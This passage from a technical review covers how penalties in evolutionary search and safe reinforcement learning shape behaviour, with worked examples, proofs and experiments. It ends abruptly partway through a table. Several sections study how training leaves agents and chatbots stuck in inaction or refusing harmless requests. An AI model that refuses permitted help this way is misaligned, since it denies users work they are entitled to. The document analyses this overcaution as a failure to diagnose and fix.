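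All these methods allow infeasible candidates during the search and return a feasible one at the end. A robot that learned the same way would try harmful behaviour during training, which is acceptable in a simulator but may not be on a real machine.

### What the proofs say about penalty size

Whether a lighter or heavier penalty works better depends on the problem. Zhou and He (2007), in *A runtime analysis of evolutionary algorithms for constrained optimization problems*, prove that higher penalties greatly speed up the search in some examples and that lower ones do so in others. For the knapsack problem, the expected time to find the best set of items ranges from polynomial to exponential in the number of items, depending on the penalty.

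Zheng (2024), in *Proven Advantage of Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms*, gives an exact minimum penalty for one family of problems. The task is to maximise one count, f₁, while keeping another, f₂, at or above a limit ε. On some bits the two conflict, so raising f₁ by one there lowers f₂ by one. Suppose the limit is 6.2. Since f₂ is a whole number, the best feasible solution has f₂ = 7. Lowering f₂ to 6 adds one point to f₁ but breaks the limit by 0.2. If the penalty is r per unit of violation, the total penalty is 0.2r, so r must exceed 5 for the penalty to outweigh the gain. Zheng's general condition is r > 1/(ε + 1 − ⌈ε⌉), where ⌈ε⌉ is ε rounded up to a whole number.

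Above that threshold, a search that flips one bit at a time reaches its target in about n log n steps, where n is the length of the string. This holds however large the penalty is, because the search can reach the boundary by single flips without leaving the feasible region.

A penalty's shape matters as well as its size. *Improved Runtime Results for Simple Randomised Search Heuristics on Linear Functions* (2020) uses a penalty so large that every infeasible solution scores worse than every feasible one. But the penalty shrinks with the violation, so it still guides the search from infeasible solutions towards feasible ones.

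Even a graded penalty doesn't guarantee a fast search. *Runtime Analysis of Single- and Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms* (2021) studies problems where item weights are random, so the constraint must hold with a given probability. The (1+1) EA receives a large penalty for each unit of violation. On instances with only two kinds of item, it almost certainly needs exponential time. Once it finds a feasible solution, it can never increase the number of items it selects. The theorem doesn't compare penalties of different sizes, so it doesn't show that a lighter one would work.

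Reinforcement learning offers some practical support for graded penalties. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained drone controllers with a safety filter, a program that replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Some earlier designs subtracted a fixed amount from the reward whenever the filter changed an action. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues got their best results by penalising the squared size of the correction, so a slightly unsafe action was penalised much less than a very unsafe one.

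### Cost limits with an adjustable multiplier

Safe reinforcement learning often uses a limit β on expected cost instead of a fixed penalty. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021), the most prominent methods for solving this constrained problem introduce a multiplier λ and maximise J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − β), where J(π) is the policy's expected reward and J_C(π) is its expected cost. The multiplier rises while expected cost is above β and falls while it is below, much like Bean and Hadj-Alouane's adaptive penalty.

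The multiplier λ plays the role of P. Suppose a harmful attempt earns no reward and counts as 1 toward the limit, a fifth of requests are harmful, and the learner cannot tell which. Attempting a request then breaks even at λ = 4, because 1/(1 + 4) is 20%. If the limit is an average of 0.05 per request, the learner's best policy is to attempt a random quarter of requests, which earns 0.2 per request on average and just reaches the limit. With a fixed penalty of 9, the same learner's best policy was to do nothing.

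A learner can also escape a do-nothing policy under this scheme. The policy's cost is 0, which is below the limit, so λ keeps falling until attempting the task scores better than doing nothing. This may take a long time. If λ starts at 9 and each update lowers it by a tenth of the gap between the cost and the limit, it falls by 0.005 per update and needs 1,000 updates to reach 4. If the limit is 0, λ never falls, and the learner keeps whatever penalty its early mistakes produced. In practice the behaviour is less regular because, as Wagener and colleagues note, these methods are numerically unstable.

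Wagener and colleagues' own method uses no multiplier. A backup policy takes over whenever the agent proposes an action that is too risky, and the agent receives a penalty of 1. The backup must be safe but need not be useful, so standing still would qualify wherever it is safe. Wagener and colleagues prove a limit on the reward lost through this protection, which depends on how often the best policy would have triggered a takeover. When future rewards shrink by 1% per step, the total reward can be at most 100. If the best policy would trigger a takeover in 5% of runs, the loss can be up to 10 points, plus any error left over from training. An overcautious takeover rule, like the death penalty, can keep the search away from the best solutions.

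### The Minmax penalty

In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) work out how large a penalty must be to make the best policy safe in tasks that end when the agent reaches either a goal or an unsafe state. Their answer, the Minmax penalty, is the smaller of R_MIN and (R_MIN − R_MAX) × D/C. R_MIN and R_MAX are the lowest and highest rewards for a single step. D, the diameter, is the longest expected time to finish from any state under any policy that is certain to finish. C, the controllability, measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of a safe ending. It is 1 when actions always work as intended and approaches 0 as outcomes become more random.

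In the simplest example, the goal is two steps away, the unsafe state is one step away, and the agent loses 1 point per step. If the reward for entering the unsafe state is −1, the best policy is to go straight there, because the agent loses 1 point instead of 2. The formula gives a threshold of −2, and with any reward below that, the agent does better by going to the goal.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that when the reward at unsafe states is below the Minmax penalty, the best policy makes an unsafe ending as unlikely as possible. A milder penalty is sometimes enough, although they state that it always leaves the best policy unsafe. For example, if the goal and the hazard are both one step away, rewards range from −1 to 0, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 0, their formula gives a penalty of −1, but −0.5 is enough to make the best policy choose the goal.

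They tested penalties between 0 and 5 in a gridworld, a small grid where the agent had to walk around a wall to a goal without entering lava. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 per step, and on a quarter of its moves a random action replaced the one it had chosen. Small penalties produced unsafe policies, while large ones produced safe policies that took longer to learn. An agent that estimated the Minmax penalty during training balanced safety and learning speed well, and it converged on larger penalties when the moves were more random.

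These agents learned slowly but were not trapped. The theory assumes that a policy that never finishes has an infinitely bad score, and in the gridworld 50 idle steps lose as much reward as the heaviest lava penalty. Doing nothing is therefore never the best policy in these tasks, however large the penalty. If an agent froze under such a reward, the learning process would be at fault. This doesn't apply to a chatbot that can end a conversation by refusing, without penalty.

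In a harder simulation, with a robot steering between obstacles, Nangue Tasse and colleagues compared their Minmax method with two constrained methods whose cost limit was 0. Robots trained with the constrained methods learned short, risky routes and kept colliding rather than freezing. Those trained with Minmax collided far less often and earned somewhat less reward.

### Four predictions of the trap account

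If inaction is a trap, experiments should come out differently than if inaction is optimal or learning is merely slow:

| Experiment | Inaction is a trap | Inaction is optimal | Learning is slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start from a competent, safe policy | it stays competent | it drifts to inaction | it stays competent |
| Vary the starting point | the outcome varies, however long training lasts | every start leads to inaction | every start leads to competence eventually |
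| Score the behaviour between inaction and competence | it scores worse than either | competence scores no better than inaction | scores rise all the way |
| Improve the search, keep the reward | it can reach competence | it still ends in inaction | it reaches competence sooner |

These experiments cannot explain why a model that learns to refuse harmful prompts also starts refusing harmless prompts that are never in its training, because the training score doesn't depend on those harmless prompts.

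The first prediction is that a policy that is already competent and safe will stay competent under the same reward. In the model with p and a, a learner that considers every request and judges 95% of them correctly earns 0.67 when the penalty is 9, and would earn less if it considered fewer. With a penalty of 99 it earns −0.23, so further training would rightly make it withdraw. Experimenters need to check the starting policy's score under the training reward, because a policy that looks competent may still score below zero.

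The second prediction is that the outcome depends on the starting point. With a penalty of 9 and 50% accuracy, a learner that begins by considering 30% of requests becomes competent, and one that begins at 10% gives up. Slow learning can produce the same contrast in a short experiment, so testing this prediction requires long training runs.

Testing the third prediction, that intermediate behaviour scores worse than either inaction or competence, is the best way to tell a trap from slow learning. A learner that considers every request with 60% accuracy earns −0.24, less than the 0 it would get for doing nothing. But the intermediate policies tested must be ones that training would pass through. An experimenter could build a policy that does nothing 99% of the time and acts competently the other 1%, and it would score slightly above zero, with the score rising as the competent share grows.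 If a learner can already act competently and training can gradually make it do so more often, the score never dips, so there is no trap.

The fourth prediction is that better search helps even when the reward stays the same. If the reward changed too, any improvement might come from the new reward no longer favouring inaction. Pham and colleagues kept the reward of their maze fixed and used human demonstrations to learn which moves to rule out. The agent both started and finished with higher rewards. This fits the trap account, but faster learning could produce the same result. The rules also continued to correct the agent's moves, so some of the gain may have come from the corrections. Switching the rules off after training would show how much the agent had learned.

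## Why do reinforcement-learning agents stop acting after early penalties?

Agents have stopped acting after early penalties in several simulated tasks, and in at least one of them inaction was clearly not the best policy under the reward. This can happen because an agent stops trying penalised actions and so never collects the evidence that would correct its estimates, or because its update rule barely changes a policy that already favours one action. Neither mechanism requires a false peak like those in trap functions.

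### Pacing on an island

The clearest case is the island agent mentioned earlier, which ended up pacing between two or three squares near its start. Mani and colleagues used a small grid world called Island Navigation, in which the only reward comes from reaching the goal. Stepping into water brings a heavy penalty and ends the attempt. The agent has to move up, down, left or right at every step, so it can't stand still, but it can pace without penalty until the attempt times out after 100 steps. The researchers made four versions of the island and picked one at random each time so the agent couldn't memorise a route.

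The agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the total future reward of each move from each square. After early falls into the water, the network gave low estimates for moves from every square, even those far from water. The agent explored less and less until it only paced.

Mani and colleagues then gave a second agent the distance from its square to the nearest water, without changing the rewards. This agent gave low values to squares beside the water and high values to squares three steps away. It explored much more of the island and learned to reach the goal, so pacing was not the best policy under this reward. The experiment doesn't show whether the first agent was trapped or just learning too slowly, because the extra input also changed what the network could learn in a few small steps.

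Mani and colleagues attribute the inaction to "primacy bias", the lasting influence of an agent's earliest experiences, which Nikishin and colleagues described in 2022. Penalties can strengthen this bias because an agent that has learned to avoid them visits fewer places, so its later experience resembles its early experience. Nikishin and colleagues' remedy was to reset the agent during training. When Mani and colleagues tried this on the island, the agent fell into the water far more often and did not perform significantly better, which suggests that an unlucky start was not the whole problem. Resetting probably failed because the agent had to fall into the water again to learn about it, and was then no better at telling risky squares from safe ones.

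### A hand that stops moving

In another experiment, Mani and colleagues trained a simulated robot hand to turn a pen to a given angle without dropping it. They used constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a method that tries to keep expected cost below a limit at every update. A drop costs 1 and can happen only once per attempt, so a limit of 0.1 allows roughly one drop in ten attempts. As the researchers lowered the limit, the hand dropped the pen less often but also did less with it. At a limit of 0.01, it learned nothing about the task and did not move.

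Mani and colleagues call the motionless hand a local optimum. It could also be the best the agent could do within the limit, if every policy it could learn for turning the pen dropped it more than once in a hundred attempts. To rule that out, an experimenter would need a policy that turns the pen, stays within the limit and earns more reward than keeping the hand still.

### Learning which situations are dangerous

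The island agent improved when it was told how far away the water was, but designers usually can't supply that information. Mani and colleagues therefore trained a second network to predict it from the agent's experience. For each situation, this network estimates how likely the agent is to reach an unsafe state in a given number of steps, up to a limit of 40 or 80. The agent receives these estimates along with its normal input, and the reward doesn't change.

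The method improved both safety and performance when they added it to CPO:

| Task | Measure | CPO | CPO with safety estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen | Reward per attempt | 4,154 | 7,176 |
| | Drops during training | 6,667 | 4,797 |
| Driving in traffic | Successful trips | 9% | 47% |
| | Total collision cost | 2,715 | 1,997 |
| Steering to a goal | Reward per attempt | 6.3 | 11.6 |

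These are averages over five runs, and the driving success rate varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points. The gains also depended on the algorithm. With another constrained method, TRPO-PID, driving success rose only from 8% to 12%.

Two further comparisons suggest that the agents had trouble telling dangerous situations from safe ones. In the first, on the steering task, the safety estimates raised the reward by about 80% when the agent had distance sensors and more than tripled it when the agent had only a camera image, which makes danger harder to detect. In the second, the estimates worked better when they were based on the agent's experience under many past policies rather than its current policy alone. A cautious policy visits few places, so it provides little evidence about the rest.

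Mani and colleagues note that the method would rate the start of a long one-way track as safe even if the track led to disaster, because the danger is many steps away.

### SafeLife and the price of side effects

In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) found a similar drop in activity when they penalised side effects. Their agents move around a grid in which dots of "life" appear and die according to fixed rules. An agent earns three points for each dot it creates in a marked cell, one for each unwanted dot it removes, and one for reaching the exit. Other patterns on the grid don't affect its score, but a careful agent would leave them intact.

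To encourage care, Wainwright and Eckersley subtracted a penalty λ for every cell that differed from its starting state, apart from the agent's own cell and its goals. If an agent removes an unwanted dot and spoils one neutral cell, it gains 1 − λ points, which is a loss when λ is above 1. They tested the agents on still grids and on grids where new dots kept appearing at random:

| Task | Penalty λ | Task completed | Average steps | Damage to neutral patterns |
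|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create dots, still grid | 0 | 48% | 499 | 0.35 |
| | 1 | 42% | 773 | 0.21 |
| | 2 | 27% | 978 | 0.13 |
| Remove dots, still grid | 0 | 76% | 69 | 0.27 |
| | 1 | 70% | 153 | 0.19 |
| | 2 | 53% | 562 | 0.10 |
| Create dots, random growth | 0 | 48% | 867 | 0.27 |
| | 1.5 | 3% | 1,001 | 0.07 |
| Remove dots, random growth | 0 | 76% | 131 | 0.28 |
| | 1.5 | 1% | 1,001 | 0.01 |

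Wainwright and Eckersley write that agents with larger penalties "tend towards inaction and never complete their goals". This describes the agents' behavior well on grids with random growth. On still grids, the agents slowed down a great deal but completed between a quarter and half of the task on average.

On the grids with random growth, even inactive agents were penalised, because the penalty rose as new dots appeared, whatever the agent did. According to Wainwright and Eckersley, the large penalties at the beginning of each level discouraged agents from moving on to a new one, and the randomness of the penalty obscured the reward for the task. An agent that had already received the early penalty on one grid could avoid another by staying there, so in that respect the reward favoured staying.

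The training method is also evidence against a trap. The penalty rose gradually, so the agents had practised the task before they faced the full amount, and early penalties are less likely to have prevented them from learning. At their level of skill, the full penalty may simply have outweighed the reward they could expect from further attempts.

Inactivity didn't always make the agents safer. When the only task was to reach the exit, a penalty of just 0.1 cut the completion rate from 64% to 6.7%, while damage to neutral patterns rose slightly, from 0.62 to 0.65. These agents had no memory and easily got caught in loops.

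### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, describe a general reason why a learner may never correct a bad first impression. They call it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. A learner that underrates an option stops choosing it, so it doesn't gather the evidence that would correct the mistake. Overrating an option is easier to correct because the learner keeps choosing it and sees the results.

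Suppose that attempting a task earns 4 points or loses 2 with equal probability, for an average gain of 1, and that doing nothing earns 0. A learner keeps attempting the task until its average result falls below zero, then stops for good. Half of all learners lose 2 points on their first attempt and stop immediately. Some of the others stop after later losses. A first win leaves a learner three losses away from stopping, so the probability q of ever stopping satisfies q = 1/2 + q³/2, which gives q ≈ 0.62. About 62% of learners therefore give up a task that is better on average than doing nothing, even though each responded sensibly to its own results.

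Denrell and March find that avoiding options after poor early results biases learners against both risky and novel options. The same bias affects competitive selection, which reproduces whatever has succeeded so far. The bias shrinks when learners adapt more slowly, less precisely or with less reliable memory. But these conditions also make learners persist longer with options that really are bad, which could mean more harmful actions from an agent in safety training.

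Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that the bias remains even if a learner samples a disliked option less often instead of avoiding it completely. If a learner tries the same gamble nine more times after a win but only once more after a loss, its expected average result is (4 + 9)/10 = 1.3 after a win and (−2 + 1)/2 = −0.5 after a loss. The mean of the two is 0.4, well below the true value of 1, because learners with a bad first result collect too little evidence to outweigh it. Denrell also shows that most learners who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for weighing evidence, end up underestimating an option's expected value.

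In *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, Toyokawa, Gaissmaier and Liljeholm (2022) restate an exact condition, derived by Denrell in 2007, under which a learner comes to prefer a safe option to a risky one that pays more on average. In their example, the safe option always pays 1, while the risky one pays 1.5 on average with a standard deviation of 1. After each choice, the learner moves its estimate of that option a fraction α of the way towards the latest result. A second number, β, sets how strongly it favours the option with the higher estimate. In the long run, the learner prefers the safe option whenever α(β + 1) is greater than 2, even though the risky option pays 50% more on average. This requires β to exceed 3 when α = 0.5, and 19 when α = 0.1. Learning more slowly or choosing more randomly therefore protects the learner from this bias,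 as Denrell and March's account predicts.

More time doesn't help this learner, because its behaviour settles into a preference for the safe option. Choosing the risky option more often would immediately raise its average reward, but it doesn't do so because it follows its own estimates of the rewards, which are biased.

The hot stove effect can help explain why the island agent kept pacing. A given move on the island always has the same result, but a network that cannot distinguish risky squares from safe ones treats them all as if they sometimes lead into the water. It lowers the estimated payoff for all of them, so the agent avoids the safe squares too and misses the chance to learn that they are safe.

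### The slow corners of softmax policies

The second mechanism can occur even when a learner knows every reward exactly. It affects policies that use softmax, a standard way of turning scores into probabilities. The policy assigns a score θ(a) to each action a. The action's probability π(a) is e^(θ(a)) divided by the sum of these exponentials over all actions. Language models use softmax to choose each piece of text.

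The policy-gradient method adjusts the scores in the direction that raises average reward fastest. For a single choice, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the gradient for each score as

π(a) × (r(a) − r̄),

where r(a) is the action's reward and r̄ is the average reward under the current policy. An action's score rises if it pays more than average, but the size of the rise also depends on how likely the action already is.

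Consider a chatbot that has three ways of replying to a delicate question:

| Reply | Probability | Reward | Reward minus average | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.3 | 0 | 2.9 | +0.87 |
| Unsafe attempt | 0.6 | −5 | −2.1 | −1.26 |
| Safe help | 0.1 | 1 | 3.9 | +0.39 |

The average reward is 0.6 × (−5) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.9. Safe help is the best reply, but the policy moves mainly towards refusal. The refusal score rises more than twice as fast as the safe-help score because refusing is three times as likely and its reward is also far above average.

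With these numbers, the setback is temporary. If each update changes the scores by a tenth of the gradient, refusal rises to about 80% after about 30 updates, while safe help stays near 15%. Safe help then starts to rise and passes refusal after about 90 updates.

The turning point depends on unsafe attempts because they lower the average reward, which makes refusal look good by comparison. Suppose the policy almost always refuses, and let h and u be the small probabilities of safe help and unsafe attempts. The average reward is h − 5u, so the refusal score changes by about 5u − h and the safe-help score by about h. The safe-help score rises relative to the refusal score only when h is greater than 5u − h, which means safe help must be more than 2.5 times as likely as an unsafe attempt.

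Even after the unsafe attempts have gone, recovery is slow if safe help has become rare. With only refusal and safe help left, and p as the probability of safe help, p grows at a rate of 2p²(1 − p)². The probability enters twice: the score changes in proportion to p, and a given change in score moves a small probability less than a large one. At the same step size as before, safe help takes this long to reach 50%:

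| Starting probability of safe help | Updates needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 66 |
| 1% | 540 |
| 0.1% | 5,100 |
| 0.01% | 50,000 |

The delay grows exponentially with the gap between the two scores. At a gap of 7, the probability of safe help is about 0.1%. Doubling the gap to 14 lowers the probability to less than one in a million and raises the delay to about 6 million updates.

Mei and colleagues show how much a policy's starting point can matter. They used three actions, with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and started two policies that each chose the worst action 94% of the time. The first policy initially chose the best action 5% of the time and the second-best 1%, and it came close to the optimum within 100 updates. The second policy started with those two probabilities swapped. It moved towards the second-best action first and took more than 7,000 updates to move away from it.

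These calculations use exact gradients, but real training estimates the gradient from sampled actions. A policy that almost always refuses will rarely sample safe help, just as the maze agent that almost always retreated rarely succeeded. Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2022) prove in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* that when a policy puts all its probability on one action, both the expected update and its random variation are zero. Near that point both are tiny, so random variation barely moves the policy either. They list three ways a policy can get there: a change in the environment, noisy updates, and pretraining on a different task. The last resembles training a chatbot to imitate many refusals before reinforcement learning begins.

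### Why a slow corner is not a trap function

In the chatbot example, the average reward is −5 times the probability of an unsafe attempt plus 1 times the probability of safe help. Because this function is linear, moving one percentage point of probability from refusal to safe help always adds 0.01 to the average reward, however often the policy refuses. Refusal is therefore not a strict local optimum, and the policy can shift from refusal to safe help without getting worse along the way.

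The (1+1) EA can leave the Trap function's false peak only by flipping all the bits at once, but a softmax policy can improve gradually from any starting point. Mei and colleagues prove that for a single choice with exact gradients, the policy always converges to the best action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, its shortfall after t updates is at most 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability the best action ever has during training. This bound is 100/t when c = 0.1 and 1,000,000/t when c = 0.001.

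The guarantee may be of little practical use. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) cites a 2023 proof by Li and colleagues that softmax policy gradients can take exponential time even when the gradients are exact. Such a run is learning slowly rather than trapped, according to the previous section's third prediction, that scores fall on the way out of a trap. But an engineer who watched it for a few thousand updates could easily mistake it for a trap.

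It also matters for the remedy, because a better update rule can fix slow learning without a jump to a very different policy. Mei and Osband study a rule that gives little weight to rare actions with below-average rewards and, in its extreme form, ignores all below-average actions. Suppose the chatbot refuses 95% of the time, attempts something unsafe 3% of the time and helps safely 2% of the time. The ordinary gradient is +0.12 for refusal and +0.02 for safe help. Leaving out the unsafe attempts changes the gradient for refusal to about −0.015 and keeps it at +0.02 for safe help, so the policy starts to move away from refusal.

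Mei and Osband prove that near such a corner, the time their extreme rule takes grows only with the logarithm of how much more likely the wrong action is than the best one. They also tested the less extreme version on a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. They first trained the network to give the same wrong answer to every image, for up to 10,000 steps, and then rewarded it for correct answers. Longer training on the wrong answer led to a higher final error with ordinary policy gradients, but made no difference with the new rule.

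Another remedy is an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over several actions. Mei and colleagues prove that this bonus makes learning much faster in the long run. But it also changes which policy is best. With a bonus weight of 1, the chatbot's best policy gives safe help 73% of the time, refuses 27% of the time and makes an unsafe attempt about 0.2% of the time. Reducing the weight later in training can remove this distortion.

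### Tasks with several steps

The linear argument covers a single choice. In a longer task, the value of an early action depends on what the agent will do later, so an action can look bad until the agent has learned the steps that follow it.

The learner in the previous section fell into this kind of trap. Its judgement was poor, so it gained by considering fewer requests, and once it considered none, it had no incentive to improve. A softmax policy always keeps some probability of considering a request, but that probability shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates. Since the learner practises only when it considers a request, its total practice grows like the logarithm of t. If it needs twice as much practice to become competent, the number of updates required is roughly squared. A learner that starts with little skill may escape eventually, but no realistic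 training run would last long enough.

Mei and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their convergence proof for longer tasks by assuming that training has some chance of starting in any possible situation. They show that this assumption can matter, because if training never reaches a situation, the gradient there is zero and the policy can settle permanently on a bad action.

Longer tasks also require agents to unlearn what they learned earlier. Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2022), in *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, prove that if n policy-gradient updates have favoured one of two actions, undoing them takes at least n updates in the opposite direction. If the step size shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, undoing 10,000 updates takes at least 29,601 in the opposite direction.

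The delay can multiply along a chain of decisions. Laroche and Tachet des Combes imagine a sequence in which each decision gets the right signal only after the next one has been corrected. Policy gradients then need at least 2^(n−1) updates for n decisions, which is 512 for 10 decisions and more than 500,000 for 20. Laroche and Tachet des Combes acknowledge that this example exaggerates the problem, partly because it requires enormous rewards.

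Their "cliff" task is more realistic and resembles a choice between helping, refusing and doing harm. At each step the agent can walk on, leave with a modest reward, or jump into an abyss and get nothing. Walking to the end earns the largest reward. Agents first learn to leave early, because most of their early walks end in the abyss or at an exit. Even with only seven positions, ordinary softmax policy gradients took a very long time to learn the full walk. Other update rules learned it much faster under the same rewards, which again suggests that agents leave early because learning is slow.

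### Shared parameters

The proofs for softmax policies assume that the learner stores separate scores for each situation. A neural network uses the same parameters for every situation, so an update after a mistake in one changes its behaviour in others. Training may then be unable to move probability from refusal to safe help in one situation alone, and the linear argument no longer rules out true local optima. In the earlier trap-function example, a learner that used one probability for all four bits of a trap really could get stuck at zero.

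Sharing can also make inaction the best policy available to a learner. Mei and Osband give an example with two equally likely situations. Acting earns 10 in the first and loses 100 in the second, while not acting earns 0 in both. A learner that can tell the situations apart acts only in the first and earns 5 on average. A learner that has to act with the same probability p in both earns −45p on average, so its best policy is never to act.

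Ordinary policy gradients find that answer, but the extreme form of Mei and Osband's rule ignores the losses in the second situation and settles at p = 1/11, for an average loss of about 4. An update rule that discounts bad outcomes can therefore reduce an agent's needless inaction in one task but make it reckless in another. Mei and Osband regard the example as a limit on their theorem rather than evidence that the method fails in practice, because their digit-recognition network also shared its parameters and recovered well.

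### When all the sampled replies score the same

Developers often train language models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several replies to the same prompt. Training compares each reply's reward with the group's average, usually divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, and makes above-average replies more likely. If every reply earns the same reward, all the differences are zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *CHASE* with safety-trained models, whose replies to a given prompt tend to be all refusals or all compliant.

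A model that refuses a harmless prompt 95% of the time will give only refusals in a group of eight replies about 66% of the time. This rises to 92% at a refusal rate of 99%, and to more than 99% at a refusal rate of 99.9%. Larger groups help, but with 64 replies and a refusal rate of 99%, about half the groups still contain only refusals. When one helpful reply appears among seven refusals and earns a higher reward, dividing by the standard deviation gives it a large weight, about 2.6 whatever the size of the reward difference. Raising the reward for helpfulness therefore doesn't make this rare update stronger.

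Training on groups of responses can also push a model towards refusal before refusals dominate. With the probabilities in the chatbot example, 43% of groups of eight contain no safe help. Nearly all of those groups contain both refusals and unsafe attempts, so the update makes refusal more likely.

A zero update can also occur when the group does contain helpful replies, if the reward measures only harm. In that case, sampling more replies will not lead training to favor the helpful ones.

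## Do diversity and novelty get a search out of a trap?

If a learner is truly trapped in inaction, a better search should free it without any change to the reward. Evolutionary computation offers two kinds of method for this. Diversity-preserving methods still favour high-scoring candidates but stop the population from becoming uniform. Novelty search and its relatives favour unusual candidates, whatever they score. Both kinds have freed searches from traps, in proofs and in experiments, but both have also failed, usually because the differences they preserved had nothing to do with escaping the trap.

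### How a population ends up on one hill

Many of the proofs use TwoMax, which scores a string of n bits by its number of ones or its number of zeros, whichever is larger. It has two equally high peaks, all ones and all zeros, with a valley between them where ones and zeros are balanced. The task is to find both peaks. A search that has reached one must flip every bit to jump to the other.

*The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sudholt, 2018) surveys how different diversity rules change one basic algorithm. That algorithm works like the (1+1) EA, the single-string algorithm analysed earlier, but keeps m strings. At each step, a mutated copy of a random string replaces the worst string if it scores at least as well. If m is small compared with n, the algorithm usually loses one of the hills, even when it starts with strings on both. One string reaches a peak first,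 and its copies replace the lower-scoring strings on the other hill before those finish climbing. The expected wait for the second peak is then on the order of nⁿ steps.

Two simple rules fail to prevent this. The first bans identical strings. With 20 bits, a population can satisfy this rule and still sit on one hill, by filling up with the peak and the 20 strings that differ from it in one bit. The second rule bans equal scores, so a new string replaces any existing one with the same score. As the population spreads down from the first peak, its new members replace strings with the same scores on the other hill, until the whole population is on the first hill.

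### Crowding

Under deterministic crowding, each child competes only with its parent and replaces the parent if it scores at least as well. A string at the top of one hill can no longer displace a string on the other. Without crossover, a population of m strings behaves like m separate searches, each equally likely to climb either hill. The chance that they all climb the same hill is 2^(1−m), so the population finds both peaks with probability at least 1 − 2^(1−m), which is 99.8% for ten strings. The expected time is on the order of m × n log n steps.

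Probabilistic crowding also has the child compete with its parent, but it picks the winner at random, weighted by score. A child with score f(y) beats a parent with score f(x) with probability f(y)/(f(x) + f(y)). This looser selection is meant to protect weaker hills. Covantes Osuna and Sudholt (2018), in *Runtime Analysis of Probabilistic Crowding and Restricted Tournament Selection for Bimodal Optimisation*, prove that the method almost certainly fails on TwoMax even in exponential time, whatever the population size.

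For example, if a 100-bit string has 70 ones, a child with 71 ones replaces it 50.4% of the time and a child with 69 ones replaces it 49.6% of the time, so selection is close to a coin toss. Mutation pulls the string back towards an even split of ones and zeros, because there are 70 ones to lose and only 30 zeros to turn into ones. The search therefore never scores much above a random string. The proof also covers OneMax, which has a single smooth hill, so this diversity rule prevents the search from climbing even a simple slope.

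Deterministic crowding does well on TwoMax because half of all starting points lead to each peak. Ten independent runs of a simple search would do just as well. By contrast, in the 20-bit version of the four-bit trap, only 21 of about a million possible starts lead to the best string. Even if every lineage that began at one of those 21 strings succeeded, a population would need about 35,000 lineages for an even chance of finding it. With 40 bits, it would need about 19 billion. Deterministic crowding protects the first population's variety, but it doesn't give a string at a false peak any new way to cross the valley.

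### Sharing and clearing

Fitness sharing lowers the score of strings that have close neighbours. It gives each pair of strings at distance d a sharing value of 1 − d/σ, or 0 if d is greater than σ. It then divides each string's score by the sum of its sharing values with every string in the population, including itself. On TwoMax, Sudholt measures distance as the difference in the number of ones and sets σ to n/2.

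With 20 bits, σ is 10. Two copies of the all-ones string score 20 each, but sharing reduces this to 10 each. A string with 8 ones scores 12, because it has 12 zeros, and it keeps its full score because it is too far from the copies to share with them. The algorithm therefore keeps this string and removes one of the copies.

Sharing can even move a population downhill. Suppose the population contains two copies of the all-ones string, a string with 15 ones and a new child with 14. The shared scores are 6.90 for each copy, 5.17 for the string with 15 ones and 5.19 for the child. The algorithm therefore drops the string with 15 ones, although its original score is higher than the child's. Many such steps take the population's lowest member through the valley and onto the other hill. Sudholt reports that a population of three or more always finds both peaks, in an expected time on the order of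 m × n log n. With only two strings, more than half of runs end with both at the same peak.

This success depends on the exact scores. Trap gives a string one point for each 1 it contains, except that the string of all 0s scores highest. A 20-bit string with a single 1 scores only one point, which it keeps in full if it has no close neighbours. The false peak, all 1s, scores 20 points, but m copies of it keep only 20/m points each, so the lone string survives only if there are more than 20 copies.

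Clearing gives the whole reward to the best string in each neighbourhood, or niche. The algorithm keeps the score of the highest-scoring string and clears the score of every other string within distance σ to zero. It repeats this with the best remaining string until it has kept or cleared every score. Since the cleared strings have equal scores, selection no longer favours those higher up the hill. Near a peak almost any flip increases the distance from it, so some of these strings drift away. One that gets as far as σ can start a new niche and climb the second hill.

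A population of n²/4 (100 strings for 20 bits) is large enough for this to work on TwoMax with σ = n/2. A separate paper, *On the Runtime Analysis of the Clearing Diversity-Preserving Mechanism* (Covantes Osuna and Sudholt, 2018), shows that the population must grow almost in proportion to n. In a smaller population, the winner's descendants keep taking over before any cleared string gets far enough away.

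They also prove that clearing finds both peaks in polynomial expected time on several classes of functions whose hills have different slopes and basins of different sizes. A cleared string's score is already zero, so a deep valley doesn't hold it back. But the string still has to reach a point from which it can climb to the other peak. On Trap with σ = n/2, the best string outside the false peak's niche is the one closest to that niche, so climbing from there doesn't lead to the other peak, all zeros.

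Clearing solves Trap if the radius σ is 1 and distance is the difference in the number of ones. Each number of ones is then its own niche, so a population of n + 1 strings can hold one string from each niche, including the string of all zeros. The same settings work for every function that depends only on the number of ones. If distance is instead the number of differing bits, the same radius makes every string its own niche, and clearing takes exponential time on some of these functions.

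The results for TwoMax are:

| Method | Finds both peaks quickly? | Population size m |
|---|---|---|
| No diversity rule | almost never | small compared with n |
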